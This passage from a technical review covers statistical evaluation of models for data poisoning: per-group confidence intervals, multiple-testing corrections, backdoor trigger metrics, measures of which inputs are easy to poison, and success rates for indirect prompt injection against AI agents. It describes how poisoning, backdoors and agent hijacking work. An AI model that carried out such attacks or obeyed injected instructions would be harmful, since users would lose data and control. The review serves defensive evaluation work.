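The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each of its members with the opposite label. The group then has equal numbers of both labels, and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine half, because the training data would be the same if the original labels were the false ones. By the theorem, the learner has a probability below one half of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data.

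Attacking a group in this way takes as many poisoned items as the group has members. With n training items in k groups, the smallest group has at most n / k members, so 250 poisoned images or fewer would be enough to attack one of 100 groups in a set of 25,000 images. If the groups are unequal, the smallest usually has far fewer members. For 1,000 items in five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population, Jagielski and colleagues calculate that 20 poisoned items are enough with a probability of 99.3%. The usual form of the bound they cite gives about 96%, which makes no practical difference. The theorem guarantees only that some group can be attacked with so few items.

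How far this applies to real models depends mainly on the third assumption. In theoretical work that Jagielski and colleagues build on, Vitaly Feldman shows that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and some linear models behave like the idealised learner, and conjectures that neural networks do too. The attack experiments only partly support this, since some groups were resistant to attack.

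The other limit, which is more useful to an evaluator, is that the theorem covers only defences that use nothing but the training data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a "diverse, carefully annotated validation dataset" might get round the theorem, because an evaluator can use trusted labels to identify which half of the data is genuine. In the theorem's setting, if the true labels within each group agree, one correctly labelled item from each of the 100 groups would expose the poisoned learner, because it is wrong about an entire group.

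Evaluators of real models have a harder task because they aren't given the groups. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that the validation set would require knowledge of the groups that an attacker might choose. Their way around the theorem therefore still requires the evaluator to list the groups, but it is an improvement because the evaluator no longer has to decide which training labels are poisoned.

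### Guarantees for many groups at once

Learning theory offers some help with the length of the list. In multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona formalised and Tosh and Hsu developed, the groups are fixed in advance and may overlap. The learner must produce one predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best simple predictor for that group. Different groups may need different simple predictors, so the learner's predictor is usually more complicated than any of them.

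Tosh and Hsu give an algorithm whose shortfall on a group g is, with high probability, at most a constant times:

√( log(|H| × |G|) / m )

Here m is the number of training examples in g, |G| is the number of groups in the family and |H| is the number of simple predictors. The number of groups appears only inside a logarithm, so the margin grows slowly as groups are added. Going from 100 groups to a million at most triples the number of examples each group needs for the same guarantee. Group size has a larger effect, since a group with a hundredth of the examples has ten times the margin.

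A related result in the same paper, which applies directly to testing, shows that the measured error is close to the true error for all groups in the family and all the simple predictors at once. The family can be infinite, provided the rules that define its groups are not too complicated. An evaluator could therefore search every group of the form "older than x and scanned on machine y" without choosing x and y beforehand. But the constants are large, so for a group of 100 items on which the model is wrong half the time, the margin of error would be about 65 points even under very favourable assumptions. The result describes how the uncertainty grows, but evaluators need other methods to put a range on a score.

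The family's complexity needs some limit, because a family containing every possible subset would include the set of the model's own mistakes, and every imperfect model would fail. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker whose filter function is more complex than the family allows, unless some group in the family closely matches the target.

These results also assume that the examples are an untampered random sample. Poisoned training data violate this assumption, and multi-group learning could then make the damage worse. If the attacker's target is one of the listed groups and most of its labels are false, the learner will be trained to fit those false labels. The theory is safer to use on a trusted test set, where it lets an evaluator score a very long list of overlapping groups.

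## Telling an attack from chance in small groups

The more groups an evaluator lists, the fewer test items each one has. A group with few items can score badly because an attacker targeted it or because the sample happened to contain several hard cases.

### What 45 correct out of 50 is worth

Suppose a model labels 45 of a group's 50 test items correctly. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but the fraction it would get right on an unlimited supply of such items, its true accuracy, may be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value for about 95% of samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives a formula known as the Wilson interval, which statisticians recommend for almost any sample size:

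(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 correct answers out of 50, the formula gives an interval of 78.6% to 95.7%. NIST's exact method for very small samples gives 78.2% to 96.7%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. For 49 out of 50, its upper limit is 101.9%. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

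| Correct answers | Measured accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

### How many items reveal a fall

Suppose an attack lowers a group's true accuracy from 90% to 80%, and the evaluator scores the clean and poisoned models on n items each. A measured accuracy has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy, so the difference between the two measured accuracies has variance (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/n = 0.25/n and standard error 0.5/√n.

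The evaluator reports a fall only if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false alarms in either direction to 5%. If the true difference were 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would exceed that threshold only half the time. Exceeding it 80% of the time (80% power) requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. For a true difference of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of items per model, 0.10 = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 14 and n is about 196. With 50 items per model, the power is only about 29%.

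The Cambridge research unit MRC CBU uses a slightly different approximation in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, and gets 201. Its other figures show how much easier it is to detect a large fall:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Items needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 80% | 201 |
| 70% | 64 |
| 60% | 33 |
| 50% | 21 |
| 30% | 11 |
| 10% | 7 |

An attack that makes a group fail completely is fairly easy to detect once the evaluator scores that group. Partial damage is much harder to detect. With a group of 50 items, the evaluator can reliably detect only drops of more than 20 points.

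### Why the worst of many groups looks worse than it is

Suppose 100 groups have 50 items each and the model's true accuracy is 90% on all of them. The number of errors in a group follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. The chance that a given group has 11 or more errors, an accuracy of 78% or less, is 0.94%. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups has that many is 1 − (1 − 0.0094)^100, or 61%. Calculating this chance for each number of errors from 1 to 50 and adding the results gives the expected number in the worst group, 10.93. The worst-group accuracy is therefore 78.1% on average, even though the model's true accuracy is the same on every group. A normal approximation gives 79.4%, which is too high because the binomial distribution has a longer tail on the side of more errors.

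Worst-group accuracy therefore tends to fall as an evaluator adds groups, even if the model is equally good on all of them. Mussard and colleagues give the expected minimum over k groups as μ − σ√(2 ln k), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' accuracies. That gives 77.1% for this example. The formula overstates the drop, especially when there are few groups. With four groups, it puts the expected minimum 1.67σ below the mean, while the figure for a normal distribution is 1.03σ. Mussard and colleagues also point out that adding groups makes it more likely that one of them really is hard for the model, in which case the low score reflects a real weakness rather than sampling chance.

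Their alternative, choosing models by mean accuracy on the three worst groups, raised worst-group test accuracy on five of six image datasets with 64 groups. On pictures of birds, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 94.2%. With 16 groups, the method did better on only three of the six. Averaging makes the score steadier but leaves most of the bias. In the example above, the three worst groups would average 79.8%, still about 10 points too low.

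The gap between groups has the opposite bias. In the same example, the best group would score 98.7% on average, so a report would show a gap of about 21 points between identical groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common measures of disparity are biased upwards. They show that the measured variance between groups is too high by exactly the average sampling variance of the group scores, which an evaluator can subtract. Recalculating a measure on resampled data, the usual way to put an interval on it, adds more noise, which the evaluator must also correct for. On a census dataset, the ordinary measures showed significant differences between groups that were no longer significant after the correction.

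### Testing more items from rare groups

The simplest remedy is to label more items from rare groups than a random sample would contain. Suppose a service sees 100,000 vehicles, of which 85,000 are cars, 12,000 are buses and 3,000 are trucks, and its developers can label 3,000 of them. A random sample would contain about 90 trucks, so if truck recall is 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Labelling 1,000 of each class reduces that to 1.3 points.

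The plain average over the new test set no longer matches accuracy on the traffic, but the developers can recover the overall accuracy by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. They picked one car in 85, one bus in 12 and one truck in 3, so each car counts 85 times, each bus 12 times and each truck 3 times. With the clean model's recalls of 95%, 85% and 80%, the weighted number of correct answers is 950 × 85 + 850 × 12 + 800 × 3 = 93,350, or 93.35% of the traffic. This estimate is slightly less certain than one from the random sample, with a standard error of 0.60 points against 0.45.

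In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a test set of chest X-rays in a similar way, taking 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups. Some combinations of label and group had fewer than 35 positive cases in the whole collection. Sampling can't fix that shortage, so the evaluator would have to collect more data.

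Weighting works only if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested what happens when these chances are ignored, using conversations in which users had rated language models' responses. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as others, then averaged the ratings as if the sample were random. The average stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. User complaints can suggest which group to investigate, but they can't show how often the model fails.

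### Scoring the same items with a reference model

The sample-size calculation above treats the two models' scores as independent. If both models label the same items, the evaluator can compare them using only the items that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose a group has 200 items, of which the reference model gets 180 right and the new model 170.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
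| Reference model right | 168 | 12 |
| Reference model wrong | 2 | 18 |

A test that treats 90% and 85% as coming from separate samples gives a p-value of 0.13, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 13% of the time if the models were equally good. McNemar's test uses only the 14 items that changed. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, which is 2 × (1 + 14 + 91)/2^14, or 0.013.

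The same two accuracies can also come from 25 losses and 15 gains. The p-value is then about 0.15, because a difference of 10 could easily arise by chance when two models disagree on 40 items. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% through 12% losses and 2% gains, about 110 items are enough for 80% power. The evaluator labels these items once and uses them for both models.

Pairing also helps with tiny groups. When the test set had only 20 trucks, the truck attack's effect was too small to see in the overall accuracy. But the attack changed 15 truck predictions from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a result with a p-value of 0.00006.

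### Correcting for the number of groups

An evaluator who tests 100 unharmed groups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The standard corrections deal with this in different ways:

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 groups needs a p-value below 0.0005. The chance of any false alarm then stays below 5%.
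- **Holm–Bonferroni** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer groups.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/100, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values.

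If the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0018 and all the others are above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm flag two groups and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, Sutariya and Petersen use Holm, and *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, uses Benjamini–Hochberg. Correction needs little extra data. Under Bonferroni, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 470 items per model with 100 groups and about 730 with 10,000. A complete collapse is still detectable, because 12 losses and no gains give a p-value just under 0.0005.

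An evaluator looking for an attack should keep to the comparison with the reference model, because groups often differ from each other for reasons unrelated to an attack. In Sutariya and Petersen's test on skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some than in others. Comparing groups with each other suits a fairness audit. Both *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* and Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with a complementary one, since testing every pair among 100 groups would take 4,950 tests.

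Corrections for multiple testing cover only the tests that the evaluator planned. Someone who looks through the scores, picks the worst-looking group and tests it on the same items has in effect tested every group. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest splitting the test set and using one part to find candidate groups and the other to test them. This also works for groups found by an algorithm.

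### Bounds for every group at once

Cherian and Candès also calculate confidence bounds that hold for all the groups together, including groups that overlap. Their method works for almost any performance measure, so an evaluator can apply it to the difference between the new model's error and the reference model's:

1. Calculate the difference in error for every group.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and calculate the differences again.
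3. Find how far each group's difference moved, scale it by the amount of noise expected for a group of that size, and record the largest movement among all the groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.
5. Scale that value back to each group's size and subtract it from the group's measured difference to get a lower bound. A matching calculation gives an upper bound.

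A lower bound above zero is evidence that the new model is worse on that group. An upper bound below 5 points, for example, lets the evaluator certify that the group has lost no more than 5 points. The scaling in step 3 is essential because the scores of tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise set the bound for every group.

The guarantee holds for large samples. In one simulation with a nominal level of 90%, the bounds held for all groups at once in 84% of trials with 100 test items and in 88% with 1,600. With 100 items, they certified about 15% of the groups that should have been certified, and with 1,600 they certified 74%.

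Cherian and Candès consider wrongly certifying a group as good a more serious mistake than wrongly flagging one as bad. They therefore limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate. They tested flagging on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Allowing about a tenth of the flags to be false, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Their proof for flags covers overlapping groups only when the outcome is yes or no. It doesn't cover the difference between two models' errors, which can be −1, 0 or 1, although they expect the method to tolerate departures from the yes-or-no condition.

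These methods assume a test set of fixed size. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) instead lets the auditor choose what to examine next based on earlier results. It tests whether accuracy is above a minimum on every group larger than a given share of the data. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on false alarms holds whenever the auditor stops. The procedure can show that some group falls below the minimum without identifying which one.

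### Borrowing information from other groups

A statistical model can make small groups' scores more precise by using the results of the others. Kawano and colleagues build on the Fay–Herriot model, which comes from survey statistics and combines a group's own score with a prediction for that group:

estimate = γ × measured score + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's score and σ² is the variance of the groups' true accuracies around the prediction. Suppose the prediction for every group is the overall mean of 90%, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a group of 50 items scores 78%. Then σ² is 9, d is about 18 and γ, the weight on the group's own score, is one third, so the estimate is 86%. With 1,000 items, γ would be 0.91 and the estimate 79%.

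Kawano and colleagues estimated how well the language model phi-4 answered 34 types of question, using about 27 labelled answers per type. The plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pulling them towards a common mean barely reduced it. They reduced it to 5.9 points by also predicting performance from the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and by pulling related question types towards each other. Fogliato and Akpinar (*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, 2024) had used a similar combination to estimate language models' accuracy on topics with few questions, and also got smaller errors and narrower intervals.

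Pooled estimates are a poor way to look for an attack, because the model assumes that the groups' true accuracies vary smoothly around the prediction, and an attacked group's accuracy does not. If an attack cut one group's measured accuracy to 15%, the formula above would report 65%. In practice the evaluator would estimate σ² from the data, and such an extreme group would increase σ² and weaken the adjustment, but the estimate would still be too high. Pooled estimates are useful for describing ordinary differences between groups, but a search for attacks should use the raw counts.

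### Variation between training runs

All these intervals and tests treat the two models as fixed and account only for variation in the test items. Training again with another random seed would also change the scores, and more test items don't reduce that variation. McNemar's test can therefore correctly show that two models differ on a group when both were trained on clean data and only the seed changed. Any such test would flag the Greek reasoning model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose recall on one kind of question collapsed with a new seed.

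Tomar compared pairs of ordinary models trained on the same census task with different seeds. The intersection of race and sex that lost the most accuracy from one model to the other fell by a median of 5.6 points more than the population as a whole. Each audit had roughly a dozen such groups, typically with 161 test items. Part of the 5.6 points comes from picking the largest of several differences, and part from retraining with a different seed. An evaluator who reports the largest fall across groups should expect a fall like this even without an attack.

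Training several models of each kind reduces this noise. Suppose a group's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between one clean and one suspect model then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points, so a 10-point fall is less than two standard deviations. With five models of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 4 × √(2/5) = 2.5 points, and the same fall is four standard deviations. The group also needs many test items, because a small set may happen to contain unusually hard ones, which are hard for every run.

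Retraining the suspect model tests its data and training recipe, not the particular model that people will use. An evaluator who has only that model can train clean models to compare with it. For example, they could train 19 clean models, compare each of them and the suspect with the same fixed reference model, and record each model's largest fall across all the groups. Provided the suspect would otherwise be just another run of the same recipe, the probability that its largest fall exceeds all 19 by chance is 1 in 20. This method accounts for the seeds, the sample and the number of groups together, but it requires 19 training runs and data that the evaluator trusts.

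*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (2026) studies the related problem of identifying groups of patients for whom different clinical models may disagree. The clearest signal came from a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses, and estimates for smaller cardiac groups were less certain. The paper advises auditors to report statistical power and corrections for multiple tests alongside the estimates. It treats a flagged group as a reason for further checks, not as proof that a model is unsafe.

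### Missed attacks and false alarms

With a fixed test set, an evaluator can reduce false alarms only by missing more attacks. In the earlier example of 100 groups of 50 items, every group has a true accuracy of 90% until an attack damages one of them. The evaluator investigates any group that scores at or below a chosen threshold.

| Line for investigation | Chance of a false alarm if nobody attacked | Chance of noticing a group cut to 80% | Chance of noticing a group cut to 60% |
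|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 76% | 28% | 29% | 99% |
| 72% | 3% | 11% | 97% |

The lowest threshold is good enough for severe attacks, but no threshold works well for the mild one. It works better to flag groups with a lenient threshold and then retest them on new items. With the threshold at 80%, a clean model has about 2.5 flagged groups on average. Labelling 200 new items for each takes about 500 items, compared with 47,000 to give every group the 470 that a Bonferroni correction requires. If the second test has 80% power and a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a drop, the two-step procedure gives a false alarm for about 6% of clean models and finds the mild attack about 44% of the time.

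Even so, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. If 5 of every 1,000 updates contained the mild attack, this procedure would catch about two of them and raise about 60 false alarms. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection of the data and the training run. How many false alarms to accept depends on the group. Missing a family of ransomware could be far worse than spending an afternoon labelling 200 more files.

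Groups too small to test need their own label. *KAISEN* flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and its description states that low power is not evidence that no disparity exists. Marking such groups "no significant change" would make them look safe. It is better to state the smallest fall that the available items could have revealed.

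## Triggered and single-input attacks, and averages of attack success

Every method described so far scores a model on ordinary test items, so it can reveal only damage to ordinary inputs. A backdoored model fails on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, and these test sets don't include such inputs.

### Why no grouping exposes a backdoor

Suppose an attacker poisons the vehicle classifier so that it labels any truck with a small yellow sticker on its door as a car. None of the 10,000 test vehicles has the sticker, so the poisoned model can label every one of them as the clean model does. If it does, accuracy stays at 93.35%, truck recall stays at 80%, and the confusion matrix doesn't change. Dividing the vehicles by camera, weather or cluster, or even treating each vehicle as its own group, wouldn't reveal the attack, because the two models agree on every vehicle. In the averaging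 identity, trucks with stickers have a test share of zero, so even a total failure on them doesn't lower the score.

Unlike the sticker attack, which no list of groups would expose, an attack on vehicles in heavy rain misclassifies vehicles that are in the test set, so an evaluator with a better list of groups would find them.

In practice the match may not be perfect, because any retraining, including on poisoned data, can change some ordinary predictions. Those changes don't reveal the trigger. A trigger can also appear by accident. If a haulage firm puts yellow stickers on its trucks' doors, those trucks form an ordinary group that an evaluator could score.

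### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers therefore report two numbers for a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, defines them as probabilities over the test set:

clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = P[ f(T(x)) = y_target ]

Here f is the model, x is a test input with correct label y, T is the function that adds the trigger, and y_target is the label the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. The attack success rate is the fraction of test inputs that the model gives the attacker's label with the trigger added.

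The attack success rate depends heavily on which inputs are counted. The clean vehicle classifier labels 8,270 of the 10,000 test vehicles "car", so by the survey's formula, a sticker meant to produce that label would have an attack success rate of 82.7% even if it had no effect. Leaving out the real cars reduces the rate to 195 of 1,500, or 13%, all of it from ordinary errors.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) avoids the first problem by adding the trigger only to images from the class under attack, and measures the ordinary error by training a model on clean labels. The clean model mistook 0.1% of trucks for deer and 6.1% of dogs for cats, so an attack success rate of 6% would indicate a real effect for trucks but none for dogs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which studies backdoors designed to be undetectable, scores a backdoored model and a clean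 one on the same triggered inputs. The difference between the scores is the target damage on those inputs. This comparison also accounts for a trigger that makes an image harder to recognise, for example by covering part of a truck.

Some triggers work on any input, while others work only on inputs from one class. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, also makes this distinction. Averaging over classes can make a class-specific trigger look weak. If the sticker turns all 300 trucks into cars but has no effect on buses, the model labels 450 of the 1,500 trucks and buses as cars, or 30%, including 150 buses it would mislabel even without the sticker. Scoring the triggered vehicles class by class would show that the attack works on every truck.

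Clean accuracy can also hide damage, especially in tests of defences. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tries to remove backdoors by pruning the network, and stops once clean accuracy drops by more than 5%. Misclassifying every truck lowers the vehicle classifier's clean accuracy by only 2.4 points. A defence could therefore remove the backdoor and stay within that limit while making the model misclassify all of a small class, so a test of a defence should also measure clean accuracy for each group.

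### The trigger has to be known

People who publish attacks know the trigger because they chose it. Someone checking a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't calculate the attack success rate. They can test a guess, but a low success rate rules out only that trigger.

The number of possible guesses depends on the kind of trigger. On a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image, a black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 512 patterns and 900 positions, which makes 460,800 triggers, few enough to try on a small network. In full colour, there are about 10^65 patterns for each position. A guess may not have to be exact, since a network can respond to similar patches. But the trigger could also be larger or spread faintly over the whole image, and the survey lists triggers that change with the content of the input.

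### One chosen input

A targeted attack uses no trigger, because the model fails on the chosen input without any change to that input. If the test set doesn't include the input, no score changes. If it does, one extra error is not noticeable in the score of any group large enough to be useful.

Comparing the suspect model with a reference model item by item would list the target among the changed predictions, along with every harmless change. If two clean versions of the vehicle classifier disagreed on 200 test vehicles, the attacker's target would be one of about 201 entries.

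The target of a single-input attack is sometimes easier to guess than a trigger. As when choosing groups, an evaluator can ask who would gain from a failure, then reliably label the most likely targets and check the model's answer on each. If the target is among them, the attack shows up as a single wrong answer.

### An average over 900 attacks

An attack on one input either works or fails, so researchers repeat it on many inputs and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, show how much this average leaves out. They tried to make a network classify each of the first 100 aeroplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. They used Witches' Brew, the attack that Jagielski and colleagues had tried on clusters, and poisoned 1% of the training images.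 For each attack they trained eight networks from different random starting points and recorded the share that gave the image the attacker's label.

The mean attack success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked on all eight networks in 528 of the 900 cases (58.67%), and on three or fewer, a success rate below 40%, in 157 cases (17.44%). The mean success rate across the 372 cases where it failed on at least one network was only about 49%.

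Eight networks give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one case, so chance must explain some of the spread. But most of it must come from real differences between the targets. If every case had the same 79% chance of success, about 15% of them would have succeeded all eight times, and about 1% would have succeeded three times or fewer.

### Which inputs are easy to poison

Xu and colleagues propose four measures of how easily an attacker can poison a given input. All four can be calculated without running an attack.

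Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) measures how often models trained on clean data label an input correctly. The input is checked after every pass through the data, over many training runs. For CIFAR-10, EPA averages 4,000 checks, from 100 networks trained for 40 passes each. An input whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training probably lies close to the boundary between two classes, where a little poison can push it across. The attack success rate was 22% for a car image with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% for one with 0.6775, and 99% for one with 0.0275.

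EPA requires the input's true label, whereas the dominant prediction score (DPS) uses whichever label the networks gave most often. That label was correct for 99.55% of the test images in the top fifth by DPS, but for only 80.24% of the whole test set. An image that clean networks consistently get wrong has a low EPA and a high DPS.

The other two measures also depend on the wrong label that the attacker wants:

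- Poisoning distance starts with a clean model and calculates the direction in which to change its internal numbers so that it gives the input the attacker's label. The distance is the smallest single step in that direction that succeeds. It requires only the finished model, and takes about 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels.
- The poison budget lower bound takes the altered model from that step and uses a theorem to calculate the smallest share of poisoned training data that could produce it. This one also needs the clean training data.

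At its extremes, EPA separated easy targets from hard ones well. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in every class, and ran 72,000 attacks on them. For aeroplanes, the attack success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Some of the successes on low-EPA images may not be due to poisoning, since a clean model often misclassifies those images anyway. When they tested the two finer measures, they removed 1,135 of 9,000 image-label pairs because the clean model already gave the attacker's label. The gap also appeared in a stricter test, where they retrained only the last layer of a network and used only images that all 100 clean runs had classified correctly by the end of training. One attack still succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones.

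Using more poison did not close the gap between high-EPA and low-EPA images. In tests on ten images of each kind, poisoning 5% of the training data gave a 72.5% success rate on the high-EPA images, while poisoning 0.1% was enough to reach 70% on the low-EPA ones.

The measures are much weaker predictors in the middle of the range. On 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the success of Witches' Brew had a correlation of −0.144 with EPA and −0.095 with DPS, and the DPS figure is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. For another attack, Bullseye Polytope, the correlations were −0.511 and −0.390. Xu and colleagues call DPS a reliable substitute for EPA, but this evidence seems too weak to support that. The distance and the budget bound each ranked the easiest and hardest wrong labels correctly for eight of the ten classes. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500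 training images in each. The images with the lowest EPA were sometimes the hardest to poison, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned the data well enough for their behaviour in training to be informative.

The final confidence of a single clean model is no substitute for measuring attack success. One set of aeroplane images with an average confidence of 99.99% had an attack success rate of 90.5%, while another with an average confidence of 99.85% had a rate of 46.8%.

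### Hardest targets for testers, weakest inputs for defenders

Xu and colleagues recommend testing an attack by ranking the test inputs by EPA and reporting the success rate on the few per cent that are hardest to attack. If an attack works only on inputs the model would probably have got wrong anyway, those successes are little evidence that it is powerful, yet they raise its average success rate over random targets. Defenders should use the same ranking to find the most vulnerable inputs and protect those first, for instance by having people check them or by comparing the answers of several models.

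The two recommendations fit two kinds of attacker. A gang that needs to get one particular program past a scanner can't switch to an easier one, so the success rate on hard targets shows how far it can rely on the attack. A vandal who would be content with any misread road sign will choose an easy one. A low success rate on the hardest targets should therefore not reassure a defender. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can compute the same ranking.

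### AI agents, task by task

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through software tools, for example by reading email, running programs or filling in web pages. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, to make it do what the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to poison any training data. Evaluators also report an attack success rate for hijacking, and its average has the same weakness.

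The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes this point in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). CAISI tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the advice still applies. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Attacks on some tasks succeeded much more often than the average, and attacks on others far less often.

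CAISI advises evaluators to report each task's rate beside the aggregate, partly because the tasks differ in how much harm they do. The 57% average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom. The malicious program had both a high success rate and serious consequences. Stealing data had a low rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because one success would do so much harm.

The rate also depends on how hard the attackers try. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on held-out tasks. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

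### Repeated attempts

Language model outputs are partly random, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times, the average success rate on the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%.

That rise is smaller than it should be if all the attacks had equal chances. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

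1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 57% and K at 25, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%. Even an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once 93% of the time. The attack never succeeded on about a fifth of the cases, so for most of those its chance per attempt must have been a few per cent at most. Repeated testing reveals this resistant subset, which the 57% average does not.

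Two models can have the same attack success rate after one attempt but very different rates after many. The table shows three hypothetical models, each tested on 100 harmful requests.

| Chance of success on each request | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 49 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on 20 requests, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% on 50 requests, 0% on the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% on every request | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

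Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this pattern in two versions of Llama 2, an older language model. They varied how randomly the models chose their words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% in nearly all the settings, while the rate over 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They also criticise a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for their own attack, with 392 responses allowed per request, and 31% for a rival, with only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

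The ranking of two attacks can reverse as well. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and one that trailed another on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. They show that, for a large number of attempts N, the success rate is approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on how the chances are distributed over the requests. Many requests with almost no chance give a small α, and the rate then climbs slowly. (One passage of the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas don't.) Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. Putting each request's measured rate straight into the formula with K gave an error of 12.04 points. A request with a true chance of 0.3% will probably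 fail 100 times out of 100 and get an estimate of zero, yet over 1,000 attempts it has a 95% chance of succeeding.

Counting a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds suits an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker with a single chance needs an attack that works every time, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. As the number of attempts increases, the first rate rises and the second falls, so a published rate means little without the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

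### Thirteen models and 41 behaviours

The largest recent set of such figures comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). In the competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios (also called behaviours). Each scenario had its own harmful action for the agent to carry out, and usually the agent also had to avoid revealing it to the user for the attack to succeed. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%.

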